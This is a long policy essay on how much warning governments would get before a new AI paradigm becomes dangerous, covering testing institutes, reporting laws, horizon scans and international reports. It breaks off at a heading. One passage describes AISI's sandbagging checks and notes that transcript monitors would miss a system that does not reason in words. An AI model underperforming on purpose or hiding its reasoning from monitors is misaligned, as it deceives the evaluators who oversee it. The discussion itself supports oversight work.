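The warning time for language models can now be estimated, because developers have begun to declare that their models have dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's internal safety framework sets capability levels that call for stronger safeguards. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), the company treated a launch as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level. Either date can mark the end of the warning time, depending on how dangerous a model must be to count.

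The beginning is harder to date. Neural networks had existed for decades when AlexNet, the network Hernandez and Brown used as their landmark, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin in October 2012. Three researchers at the University of Toronto had built it and trained it on two gaming cards. By the following March, Google had bought the small company they had set up, so the method passed from a university group to a small firm to a frontier developer in about five months. But image recognition never became dangerous in the sense used here, so the closest thing to an end date for neural networks is the one for language models, which are also neural networks.

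The transformer paper appeared in June 2017 and was mainly about translation. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and showed that a big enough language model could do many tasks that nobody had trained it for. ChatGPT brought the technology to the public in November 2022.

| Sign | Date | Months to "High" (February 2026) | Months to "Critical" (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | October 2012 | 160 | 167 |
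| Transformer | June 2017 | 104 | 111 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 69 | 76 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 39 | 46 |

By this measure, the warning time was more than 13 years for neural networks and nearly nine for the transformer. Even a government that noticed nothing before ChatGPT had 39 months, about twice the illustrative response time of 19 months. The UK AI Security Institute began testing models in November 2023, 77 months after the transformer paper and 27 months before the first of the two declarations. The British government was therefore late to notice but still had longer than the illustrative response time, though starting to test models is only part of a response. The final period was much shorter. OpenAI went from "High" to "Critical" in about seven months, and a cabinet that started deliberating at "High" could easily have reached no decision by then.

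Planning on nine years of warning next time would be a mistake. The transformer is a stage in the history of neural networks and both rows end on the same day, so the two cases are really one long development counted from two starting points. Even two independent cases would be weak evidence of how often warnings are short. If half of all paradigm shifts gave less than two years of warning, two long warnings in a row would still occur a quarter of the time.

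The starting dates also depend heavily on hindsight. *AI Generations* (2025) stresses that the event often taken as the start of the deep learning era built on algorithmic work from the preceding decades, so a historian could choose a much earlier date. An official in June 2017 could have caught the start only by tracking every promising paper on translation that year. The end dates are uncertain too, because they record when one company made a declaration about its own model under its own rules. An attacker may have been able to do harm with a model before then, or the rules may be too cautious and the model not yet dangerous.

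Byrnes points out that it took only five years to get from no language models at all in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, and that people spent part of that time building huge data centres and training a large pool of experts. What worries me most is that both now exist. If a new method can use the same chips and engineers, it could give a good deal less warning even if the science is equally hard.

### When AI does the research

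Some of the engineers may be AI systems. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Research involves more than writing code, and in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

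The companies reported these figures about their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figures also measure who does the work rather than how much faster it goes. A rough conversion assumes that the work Claude leads takes no time and that everything else goes at its old speed. If Claude leads a share s of the work, research then takes 1 − s of the time it used to. With s = 0.26, a warning time of 24 months that consisted entirely of research would shrink to just under 18. The illustrative government with its 19-month response would finish about a month late instead of five months early. If s reached 0.8, the warning time would be under five months.

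The real effect could be smaller, because AI-led work still takes time and human supervision, or larger, because AI can also speed up work that people lead. Models that are good at improving language models may not be equally good at finding something to replace them. Byrnes doubts they would be, and expects language models to remain a research tool like software libraries and search engines. He doesn't think this matters much to his argument, since he expects a sudden jump even without self-improving AI.

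Computing power sets another limit. Economists often treat AI capability as the quality of the algorithms multiplied by the computing power used for training, C = A × T. On that model, a tenfold improvement in algorithms immediately brings a tenfold gain in capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects this model because past improvements in algorithms have helped mainly at large scale. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only as long as T is larger than A. If T is 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability tenfold, but improving it further to 1,000 does nothing until more data centres are built. Automated researchers could then find better algorithms faster than construction allows anyone to benefit from them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is more guarded, and says scale dependence could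 be part of a plausible argument for or against a runaway acceleration in software, depending on other assumptions.

A small firm or university group with an AI-generated idea would still have to find the chips to test it, and an outsider could notice the search. A frontier developer already has the chips, and it has the best automated researchers, sometimes months before anyone else can use them. It could go from idea to large-scale test without hiring, raising money or ordering anything unusual.

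## What model-testing institutes and reporting rules for developers can see

If a frontier developer is using a new method internally, a government would probably have to learn about it from the company itself. The government could test the company's new models, which so far happens mostly by voluntary agreement, or pass laws that require developers to report.

### How a testing institute gets to know a model

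Under voluntary agreements, the major developers give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) access to models before deployment, The Indian Express reports. The institute's staff send requests to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model, through an API (an interface that lets one program use another). According to AISI, the version it tests sometimes has different safeguards from the public one. Staff often cannot fine-tune the model, so they may underestimate what others could get it to do.

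They then give the model a set of tasks. Some are question sets marked by software, while others require a long piece of work, such as a laboratory protocol, or place the model in a simulated environment where it has to act. Experts also try to get past the model's safeguards, and in some studies volunteers attempt a job with and without the model's help. For its published trends, the institute usually runs each task ten times per model, averages the results and plots the best score so far against release dates. The findings also inform the government's work with AI companies and national security bodies, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025).

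All of this assumes that the institute already knows the developer. A university group with a promising new kind of network is unlikely to have an agreement with AISI, and AISI would need some reason to propose one. Testers also need a model that is finished enough to run behind an API and that won't change after they test it. Most of the tasks require a system that takes instructions and answers in text. Measuring a trend requires earlier systems of the same kind, and the first system of a new kind would be a single point on a chart of language models.

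### The Frontier AI Trends Report as evidence

AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, drawing on research on more than 30 systems over two years. It is unusually good evidence about those systems. The institute wrote many of its own questions, kept the details of high-risk tasks secret and compared models with human experts. In late 2023 the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they succeeded more than 40% of the time. (Models have improved a good deal since, so the figures themselves are out of date.)

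The systems, however, are language models. The UK AI Security Institute chose models released between 2022 and October 2025 that were at the frontier and most likely to end up in high-stakes use. An early system of another kind would probably have been too weak and too little used to meet either condition, so its absence from the report is not evidence that it doesn't exist.

AISI found that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months, but it warns that its report "should not be read as a forecast". The trend describes successive versions of one technology, so a planner can't use it to work out when a different technology might overtake them.

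Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, are a useful test of how well this kind of monitoring handles a change of method. OpenAI released its first one in September 2024. The British and American institutes jointly tested the full version, o1, before its release that December. They could do this because the model came from a company they already worked with and, like its predecessors, took instructions in text. The institutes might have taken much longer to notice the same change at an unknown company.

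AISI plans to publish regular editions. As of November 2026, it does not seem to have published a second, though it has published separate results. Its May 2026 report on AI oversight, based on interviews with 25 experts, did consider architectural change.

### Which tests would work on something else

A cyber range, a network of computers that imitates the target of an attack, would be one of the easier tests to reuse on a new kind of AI. In one of AISI's ranges, the system has to find nine "flags", which are snippets of text, by carrying out a multi-step attack. The score depends on whether the system finds each flag, regardless of how the system works internally. If the system did not use language, engineers would have to write an adapter to turn its outputs into commands, but they could score it the same way.

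The autonomy tasks would only partly carry over to a new paradigm. Testers could still check whether a program works, whatever kind of system wrote it, but the instructions are in English and AISI sorts the tasks by how long they would take a human expert. That time has been a fairly good guide to difficulty for language models. A different kind of system might easily complete some ten-hour tasks and fail at some ten-minute ones, so a single figure for task length would mean very little as a measure of its ability.

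Another problem is that AISI's self-replication tasks are suited to systems stored as files of numbers. They cover obtaining a model's weights (its trained parameters), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and staying there. If what a system had learned existed only in the physical state of an analog chip, it might have no file to copy, and a low score would be little evidence of whether people could control it.

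Most of the chemistry and biology questions would be useless for testing a system that could not converse. AISI has over 280 open-ended questions in each subject, and a program that was very good at designing pathogens could score zero on all of them. That would be worse than having no result, because the score might falsely reassure people. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a similar set of 600 chemistry questions, which Scale AI developed with the US testing centre and tried on roughly 30 frontier models. The set is meant to measure how much a model helps a person who asks it questions.

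Studies with human volunteers would probably carry over best to a new paradigm, since they measure what the person achieves. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used frontier models to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet. Researchers could run the same comparison with any tool a person can operate. But they have to recruit people and wait for them to do the work, so this is a poor way to screen dozens of unfamiliar systems.

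The institute's checks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, depend much more on language. In one, an automated monitor searched more than 2,700 transcripts for models reasoning "out loud" about underperforming and found none. A system that doesn't reason in words would leave no such reasoning to read. AISI has also tried probes, small classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. These might work on other neural networks, but someone would have to train new ones, which requires access to the system's internals.

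Even the tests that carry over would probably understate what a new system could do at first. Language models do better with a good scaffold, the software around the model that lets it use tools and break up a task. Two weeks of concentrated work on a scaffold raised one leading model's score on a set of AISI's cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. Engineers have spent years learning such techniques for language models, but nobody would have that experience with a new kind of system.

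### The American centre

The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The government recently renamed it CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its duties as being industry's main contact in government, making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations. These evaluations concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". An early-stage paradigm has no demonstrable risks, so it would fall outside that focus until late in its development. The remit also includes assessing foreign systems, and the centre has tested open-weight Chinese models, which it can do without anyone's permission.

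The agreements give the centre good access to a few companies. It signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already renegotiated its earlier partnerships, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, which makes it easier to find out what a model can do. If one of these five companies changed its method, the centre would have a fair chance of testing the result before its release.

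The US centre has very little capacity to look further. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST took over as acting director, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

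Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three senior officials to the White House. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money. The money probably matters more for detection, because an office this small will spend nearly all its time on the models that large companies bring to it.

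An executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary scheme under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners". Earlier drafts had allowed 90 days. Officials decide which models the scheme covers with a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review Of AI Models*. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises the president, understood it to apply only to models that represent "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", as CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports. The scheme would therefore not cover a system that was dangerous only in biology. The order also rules out using the scheme to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking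 voluntary review of new models* (2026).

Thirty days is short if the test is the government's first sign of a new paradigm, because the government in the illustrative example needed 4 months for verification alone.

### The dispute over British access

Voluntary access to models can quickly become uncertain. In September 2026, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had said that the model was available only to some US organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

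Politico then reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official, who said that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. It also reports de Zoete's reply that AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

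The restriction does not seem to have lasted. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the US administration had reversed its request. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed the same month that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely. But Narayan told reporters, according to The Indian Express, that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

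AISI has more money than any other government-backed body of its kind, but it still could not insist on seeing a model. A longer restriction would be a serious problem if the model used a new method. Only the American centre would test it early, and that centre has stopped publishing, so the British government might have to rely on whatever the US government chose to share.

### Who has to report

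Legal duties don't depend on goodwill, but legislators have limited them by size.

| Law | Who has to report | Main reporting duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Keep technical documentation, including architecture and training method, for the regulator to request; notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10²⁵ threshold; report serious incidents |
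| California, Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days; the largest also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, with limits close to California's after amendments in 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours |

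Illinois has also adopted a law aimed at large developers.

The EU's documentation duty is the most useful of these for noticing a new paradigm, because it covers how a model works as well as what might go wrong with it. California's requirement to report on internal use could also help, since a developer may use a powerful model for months before releasing it. But the requirement applies only to the largest companies, and they can summarize risks without explaining the method that creates them.

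The thresholds would miss some important cases. A new method that matched GPT-4 with a hundredth of the computing power would need about 2 × 10²³ operations, a fiftieth of the EU's higher threshold and a five-hundredth of California's. The EU's basic duties might still apply, because the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. The brain-like system that Steven Byrnes imagines would need about 2 × 10²² operations, which is below all three thresholds.

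The revenue limit leaves out young companies, even well-funded ones. Yann LeCun's start-up AMI has raised more than a billion dollars, but money from investors isn't revenue. If AMI trained a very large general-purpose model, California's basic duties would apply to it, but not the extra ones. The rules mostly don't cover universities either. The EU's AI Act excludes models used only for research before they go on the market, and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed in 2025 exempted accredited universities doing academic research.

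There is good reason for these limits. A graduate student with a new idea shouldn't have to file a safety framework, and an office that received one from every laboratory wouldn't be able to read them all. The laws also allow some adjustment. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel, and California's technology department must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year. But the Commission can only designate a model it knows about, and if a new paradigm becomes dangerous quickly, an annual review could use up most of the warning time.

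### If large training runs stop being a good guide

The thresholds rest on the assumption that capability comes mainly from large training runs. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, examined this assumption just as developers were starting to change their methods. The assumption had been convenient for governments because it let them predict roughly how good a model would be and place the burden of regulation on a few rich companies.

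By early 2025, the largest pretraining runs had reportedly disappointed their developers, who were turning to reasoning models. These models gain capability by using more computing power while they answer, which a count of training operations doesn't include. Caputo uses the term "pretraining frontier" for the most that pretraining alone can achieve, and asks what would happen if it turned out to be a hard limit.

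Caputo expects that other companies would catch up with the leaders. The leaders would need fewer chips for pretraining, so chips would become cheaper and easier to get, and some researchers would leave to start their own companies. Investors could no longer predict who would succeed, so they might make many small investments. A regulator would then have to follow many companies trying different things, with no single threshold for identifying the ones that mattered. Caputo thinks that AISI in particular might be overwhelmed.

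His best suggestion for detection is that regulators who can't monitor every company should monitor the sources of progress instead. He reasons that there will probably be fewer approaches than companies pursuing them, so a team that understood the state of the art in each approach could notice a breakthrough without having watched the company that made it. He admits this works only if the sources of risk are fairly predictable. If new architectures made small models capable of serious harm, he sees no option except more monitoring.

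Caputo also gives the main counterargument, that scale may return in another form. Companies with the most chips have an incentive to look for methods that use them. Reasoning models need more computing power to answer a question, and developers can also use computing power to generate synthetic training data. Automated research could even use it to produce new ideas. On this view, a dangerous system would still need a lot of computing power, whatever method its developers used, and few organisations could supply it.

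Nearly two years later, the evidence mostly supports this reply. Progress has continued, and the strongest models still come from a handful of companies, most of which American and British testers already knew. California's threshold also accounts for the shift of computing power to later stages of training, because it counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. But reasoning models are weak evidence about a replacement for language models developed elsewhere, because they are modified language models from companies that already had the chips.

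The need for scale also helps governments detect only the first developer to reach a new paradigm, since later ones will need less computing power. The UK AI Security Institute describes the time before a capability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer". Governments can use this time to prepare defences, but only if they recognise that the first system uses a new paradigm.

A system detected because of its scale is also detected late. Suppose a developer notifies the European Commission on the day it starts a very large training run with a new method, and that training and final preparations take six months. Even with no detection lag, the illustrative government needs 13 months, so it would finish 7 months after the system was ready.

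## What horizon scans and the International AI Safety Report cover

Testing institutes and reporting rules mostly reach companies that a government already knows about. To learn about others, governments can use horizon scanning, the organised search for early signs of developments that may matter later, and international reports in which scientists summarise what researchers know about AI. Several of these scans and reports discuss alternatives to language models, but a government might still not learn about a new paradigm from them in time.

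### How a scan works

Horizon scanners collect possible signs of change from papers, news, patents and conversations with experts. They group these, so that six articles about the same battery count as one item. Experts then rate each item, typically for how new, likely and important it is, and the scanners report the few with the highest ratings.

One of the longest-running scans covers wildlife conservation. William Sutherland, a conservation scientist at Cambridge, has led it every year since 2009. A couple of dozen participants consult their networks and propose issues that few conservationists know about. Everyone scores the full list privately, which keeps the most senior person from deciding the result. The group then discusses the leading candidates and scores them again, and the top 15 go into a journal article.

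A strange idea about AI would probably get through the collection stage but fail at the rating stage. Suppose 25 people each give a paper on spiking neurons a score out of ten. One understands it and gives it a ten, while the other 24 have barely heard of the subject and give it a three. The average is (10 + 24 × 3)/25 = 3.28, so the informed score raises the average by about a quarter of a point. A scan for new AI paradigms should probably keep the items that experts disagree about most, as well as those with the highest averages.

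The broadest review of current practice is the OECD's *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026), which draws on 129 international exercises from 2020 to 2025. These range from the work of small units inside one government to international initiatives, and some now use AI to analyse their material. The OECD identifies difficulty in interpreting early signals as a weakness, and calls for robust standards and more international collaboration. One contribution to the review, *Scan of scans* by the German institute Fraunhofer ISI, synthesises 64 openly available technology scans.

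The number 129 is a poor measure of how well anyone is covering AI. Scanners read each other's reports, and without common standards it is hard to tell whether two teams found a technology independently or saw the same article. General scans also have to cover all of science. In its summary, the OECD highlights advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering, and mentions AI as a tool for scanning. A team with 15 places on its list may give AI one or two of them, and those are likely to go to that year's developments in language models.

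### "Technology surprise" in the British government

The UK's Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, has a team for this work. It defines "technology surprise" as a disruptive and unexpected development in science or technology. In techUK's *Scanning the horizon for the next technology surprise* (2025), the office describes three ways one might happen: a major breakthrough, a new use or rapid adoption of an existing technology, or several technologies converging. A replacement for language models would be the first kind, and a hybrid would be closer to the third.

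The office scans for weak signals through desk research, contacts in other departments, and experts in industry and academia. When a signal looks important, the office can also produce a rapid assessment for the department concerned, examining the signal closely enough to decide whether it matters. SwissCore's *Governance of Emerging Technologies* describes a guide for policymakers that treats horizon scanning and technology assessment as different approaches, along with strategic foresight and text mining.

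The Government Office for Science has also built a taxonomy of more than 350 technologies in eight families, with help from over 150 experts, so that departments can understand one another. *Helping government to understand the technologies of the future* (2025) reports that officials had been using different words for the same or overlapping technologies. The office uses its scanning to find new entries. It accepts that the structure is a matter of judgement, since quantum computing, for instance, fits equally well under quantum technology and future computing.

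A shared vocabulary should help officials compare what they have seen, but at first it will have no term for a new paradigm. An official who came across an early paper on one would probably classify it as machine learning, along with thousands of other papers. The Government Office for Science points out that new technologies often combine several innovations, which makes them even harder to classify.

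The office's example of a technology surprise is the public release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the surge of interest that followed. It says the signals from horizon scanning since late 2022 have been "numerous and clear", but these signals came after the surprise. By the time of the release, the transformer paper had been public for 65 months and the GPT-3 paper for 30. Officials could have read both, but they apparently failed to foresee how quickly people would start using the technology.

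The office then consulted over 40 experts about what AI would do for robotics, and analysed publications, patents and private investment. It wanted to separate hype from sound science, as anyone assessing a claimed breakthrough must. It found that AI could make robots much more adaptable, but that language models still make odd errors and that robots need their own datasets and models. Much of the work was about how British industry could benefit. Governments pay for scans partly to find opportunities, and people looking for the next growth industry may well overlook a method that has no commercial use yet.

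The techUK article concedes that something could still happen that no one could have predicted.

### What the scans say about other kinds of AI

In papers published in October 2023 for the AI summit at Bletchley Park, the British government said that new approaches to general capability would emerge. The papers left out narrow systems, however powerful. This made the subject manageable for a two-day summit, but it would also have excluded a program that could only design pathogens.

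The Government Office for Science wrote its first set of scenarios for AI in 2030 the same year and published it in April 2025. Departments have used the scenarios to stress-test their policies. For the 2026 edition, the UK government brought in the AI Security Institute and outside experts because AI capabilities, investment and international politics had changed so much. Officials can use scenarios to prepare for a new paradigm, but not to detect one. For example, they could ask whether a plan based on monitoring data centres would still work if computing power stopped being the constraint, a possibility the scenarios leave open.

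The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA) is a foundation that asks researchers what their fields might produce in 5, 10 and 25 years. Its *Alternative AI* describes three alternatives to relying only on deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. Neurosymbolic AI combines learning from data with structured representations of knowledge. Causal AI tries to learn what causes what, rather than only what occurs together. Bayesian AI uses probability to handle uncertainty and keep learning.

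The entry's forecasts depend on whether the scaling laws hold. If they do, GESDA expects the alternatives to become "intellectual backwaters" within five years. If scaling runs into fundamental barriers, it expects the most advanced systems to combine modules that run very different algorithms. GESDA calls the next five years "entirely unpredictable", yet its headline for the 25-year horizon is that deep learning continues to dominate. A 25-year forecast should be less certain than a five-year one, so the headline is best read as one possible outcome.

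An official could still treat evidence that scaling had stalled as a reason to spend more time on the alternatives. That signal would be less useful if a new method overtook language models while they were still improving. GESDA's main success story for neurosymbolic AI, a system that solves difficult geometry problems, came from Google DeepMind, which governments already watch.

GESDA also asks researchers to rate how uncertain future breakthroughs in a field are, how much they could transform research and society, and how much anyone can do about them now. Uncertainty seems to raise a field's rating, whereas it would lower the rating in a typical scan, which rates likelihood. This makes GESDA's approach better suited to finding a new paradigm.

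The most relevant document is the April 2026 study by the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). It covers 15 approaches, including new architectures, other training methods and new kinds of hardware. Horton reports that the centre assessed how each might overcome current systems' limitations in performance, reliability, adaptability and originality. The centre also expected access to large-scale computing power to keep separating the leading countries from the rest, which somewhat supports the view that a new paradigm will need a visible scale-up.

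The centre made four recommendations to the British government:

- monitor emerging paradigms and create a standing, cross-disciplinary function to assess AI for national security;
- train people in large-scale engineering, in skills that transfer between methods, and in niche specialisms;
- pay for secure places to test advanced systems, and for shared access to unusual hardware;
- speed up the adoption of AI, including in the public sector.

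The first nearly describes the work of detecting a new paradigm. The second and third matter just as much, because an official who reads about a remarkable result on an analog chip can't check it without access to the chip and someone who understands it. Increasing adoption has little to do with detection, though it may be good policy. The centre also called for more secure ways to share information with frontier laboratories.

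*CETaS Outlook* (Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva, 2026) reports that the centre's staff already meet government and industry partners every quarter to discuss technological trends that could affect national security. If a sign appears at a random time, the next quarterly meeting is a month and a half away on average, compared with six months for an annual one. However, the themes for 2026 were broader than new paradigms and included AI's growing autonomy and its spread into the physical world. A list of 15 known approaches will also go out of date, which is presumably why the centre asked for a standing function.

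### What the International AI Safety Report includes

Governments at the Bletchley summit also asked for an international scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, chairs it. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) came out in February 2026, thirteen months after the first.

More than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report. A writing team of over 30 had full control of the content and made no policy recommendations. Specialists reviewed early drafts, and the full draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups and a panel with members from over 30 countries and international organisations. The panel's member list includes China but not the United States, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the industry reviewers. The UK AI Security Institute provides part of the secretariat.

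The International AI Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The definition doesn't depend on how a system works, so it could include a new paradigm. Bengio and colleagues count robot controllers as well as models that predict the structure of many kinds of biological molecules, because people can adapt those models to many tasks. The report might therefore cover some software for designing pathogens.

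The International AI Safety Report's focus is narrower than its definition of general-purpose AI. The second edition concentrates on risks that arise "at the frontier" of capability, while the first also covered topics such as bias and copyright. A promising new method usually starts out well behind the frontier, so it mostly falls outside that focus until it catches up. Bengio and colleagues explain general-purpose AI in terms of deep learning and note that most leading models use the transformer, which is accurate for the field in 2025.

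The edition relies on evidence published before December 2025. If a paper describing a new method appeared that December and the third edition came out in February 2027, readers would wait 14 months for the report to cover it, more than twice the illustrative government's six-month detection lag. Bengio and colleagues call existing reviews of AI capabilities, including their own, "static snapshots".

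The International AI Safety Report's chair and lead writers had already concluded that annual publication was too slow. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explained why they were issuing a shorter update in October 2025. In January, reasoning models were new and their implications were uncertain. By October, millions of people used them daily, and the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to about 25%. A second update, on technical safeguards and risk management, followed in November.

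The updates reduce the delay, but the first still came nine months after the main report and 13 months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. OpenAI, one of the world's best-known AI companies, had announced that model publicly. The three writers also observed that people quickly get used to new capabilities, which makes it harder to judge how fast capabilities are growing.

They inferred that developers would find more clever techniques, because most of the gains had come without larger training runs. This inference also matters for new paradigms.

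### Where it discusses new methods

The 2026 report discusses unexpected change in several places. Bengio and colleagues write that after 2030 researchers may "discover new approaches that sidestep current bottlenecks" in data, chips, money and energy. They describe continual learning as a key area of development. They also cover emergent capabilities, which appear suddenly instead of improving gradually. For example, language models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. They also warn about "unknown unknowns" that nobody is considering yet.

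Bengio and colleagues also describe changes that would make a new developer harder to spot. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a more powerful one, which can pass on advanced capabilities cheaply, though it can't directly produce a system more advanced than the best existing one. Decentralised training spreads the work over many machines or sites, which reduces the need for one large data centre. They conclude that groups with fewer resources are increasingly able to develop powerful systems.

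Their treatment of the years to 2030 uses four scenarios that they developed with the OECD, all of which they consider plausible.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Fast at tasks that take people hours, but unreliable and in need of a lot of help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that struggle to learn new skills | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
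| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many professional tasks lasting a month | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | As good as people or better at cognitive work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI improves. In the first, language models reach their limits and no major breakthrough overcomes them. In the last and fastest, the gains come "within existing paradigms", with help from better algorithms and AI coding assistants. Bengio and colleagues compare this scenario to progress in DNA sequencing, but they attribute that progress to new sequencing paradigms. Yann LeCun expects language models to stall and something else to overtake them, which fits only loosely into any of the four scenarios.

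Citing a 2024 study, Bengio and colleagues report that algorithms become two to six times more efficient each year. They also write that progress at the upper end of current estimates could cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. But sixfold improvement each year for four years would cut it by a factor of 6⁴, or about 1,300. A factor of 10 to 100 implies yearly improvement of roughly 1.8 to 3.2 times, in the lower part of the range. Planners should check this number because it affects how long legal compute thresholds remain useful. If the factor is 1,300, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would need less than 10²³ in 2030, and the thresholds would stop covering dangerous models much sooner, even without a new paradigm.

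In the same discussion, Bengio and colleagues write that it will be important to monitor the rate of algorithmic innovation and the emergence of qualitatively new capabilities. They add that regulators may need rules that can cope with rapid changes in how people develop AI and the resources this requires. This is good advice, but governments would still have to work out who should do the monitoring and how.

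### Summarising evidence and searching for surprises

The International AI Safety Report serves a different purpose from a horizon scan, so it would be unfair to judge it as one. It summarises the evidence in terms that experts nominated by dozens of governments can take seriously, so it has to rely on published results, preferably confirmed by more than one group. Horizon scanners have to work with a single paper, a rumour or a puzzling job advertisement, and accept being wrong most of the time. If Bengio's team included 40 speculative methods in each edition and 38 came to nothing, governments would have less reason to trust the rest of the report.

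Review also makes it harder to include early signs of a new paradigm, because reviewers can ask for better evidence in each round of comments, and there won't be any yet. By the time there is, much of the warning time may have passed. Bengio and colleagues describe a version of this problem as the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may choose ineffective measures, but waiting may leave society exposed.

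The newer UN panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has the same strengths and the same limitation. The General Assembly created it in 2025, and its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, covers seven domains, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety, so other paradigms have to share space with many other subjects. The report's central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities. Fudan University describes the panel's task as recording where the world's scientists agree and disagree.

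Recording disagreement could help, because the panel could then report doubts about language models even without a consensus. The panel also plans thematic briefs on emerging or fast-moving issues, and it could publish one on new paradigms before its next annual report, which is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027. But Bengio both co-chairs the panel and chairs the safety report, and the two bodies read much of the same research. If neither mentions a method, that shouldn't count as two independent reasons to ignore it.

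The US Defense Department's AI Futures Steering Committee has a remit closer to searching for new paradigms. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress required the department to set up the committee by April 2026. By law, the committee must analyse where technologies that could lead to artificial general intelligence are heading, specifically including neuromorphic computing and new chip designs, and assess what rival countries are doing. Few official bodies have a legal duty to look at hardware outside the mainstream.

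The committee's report to Congress isn't due until January 2027, and its mandate expires at the end of that year. Its focus on general intelligence may also cause it to miss a narrow system that is dangerous in one field. A temporary committee can produce a good assessment, but another body will have to detect any new paradigm whose first signs appear after 2027.

### How accurate past scans have been

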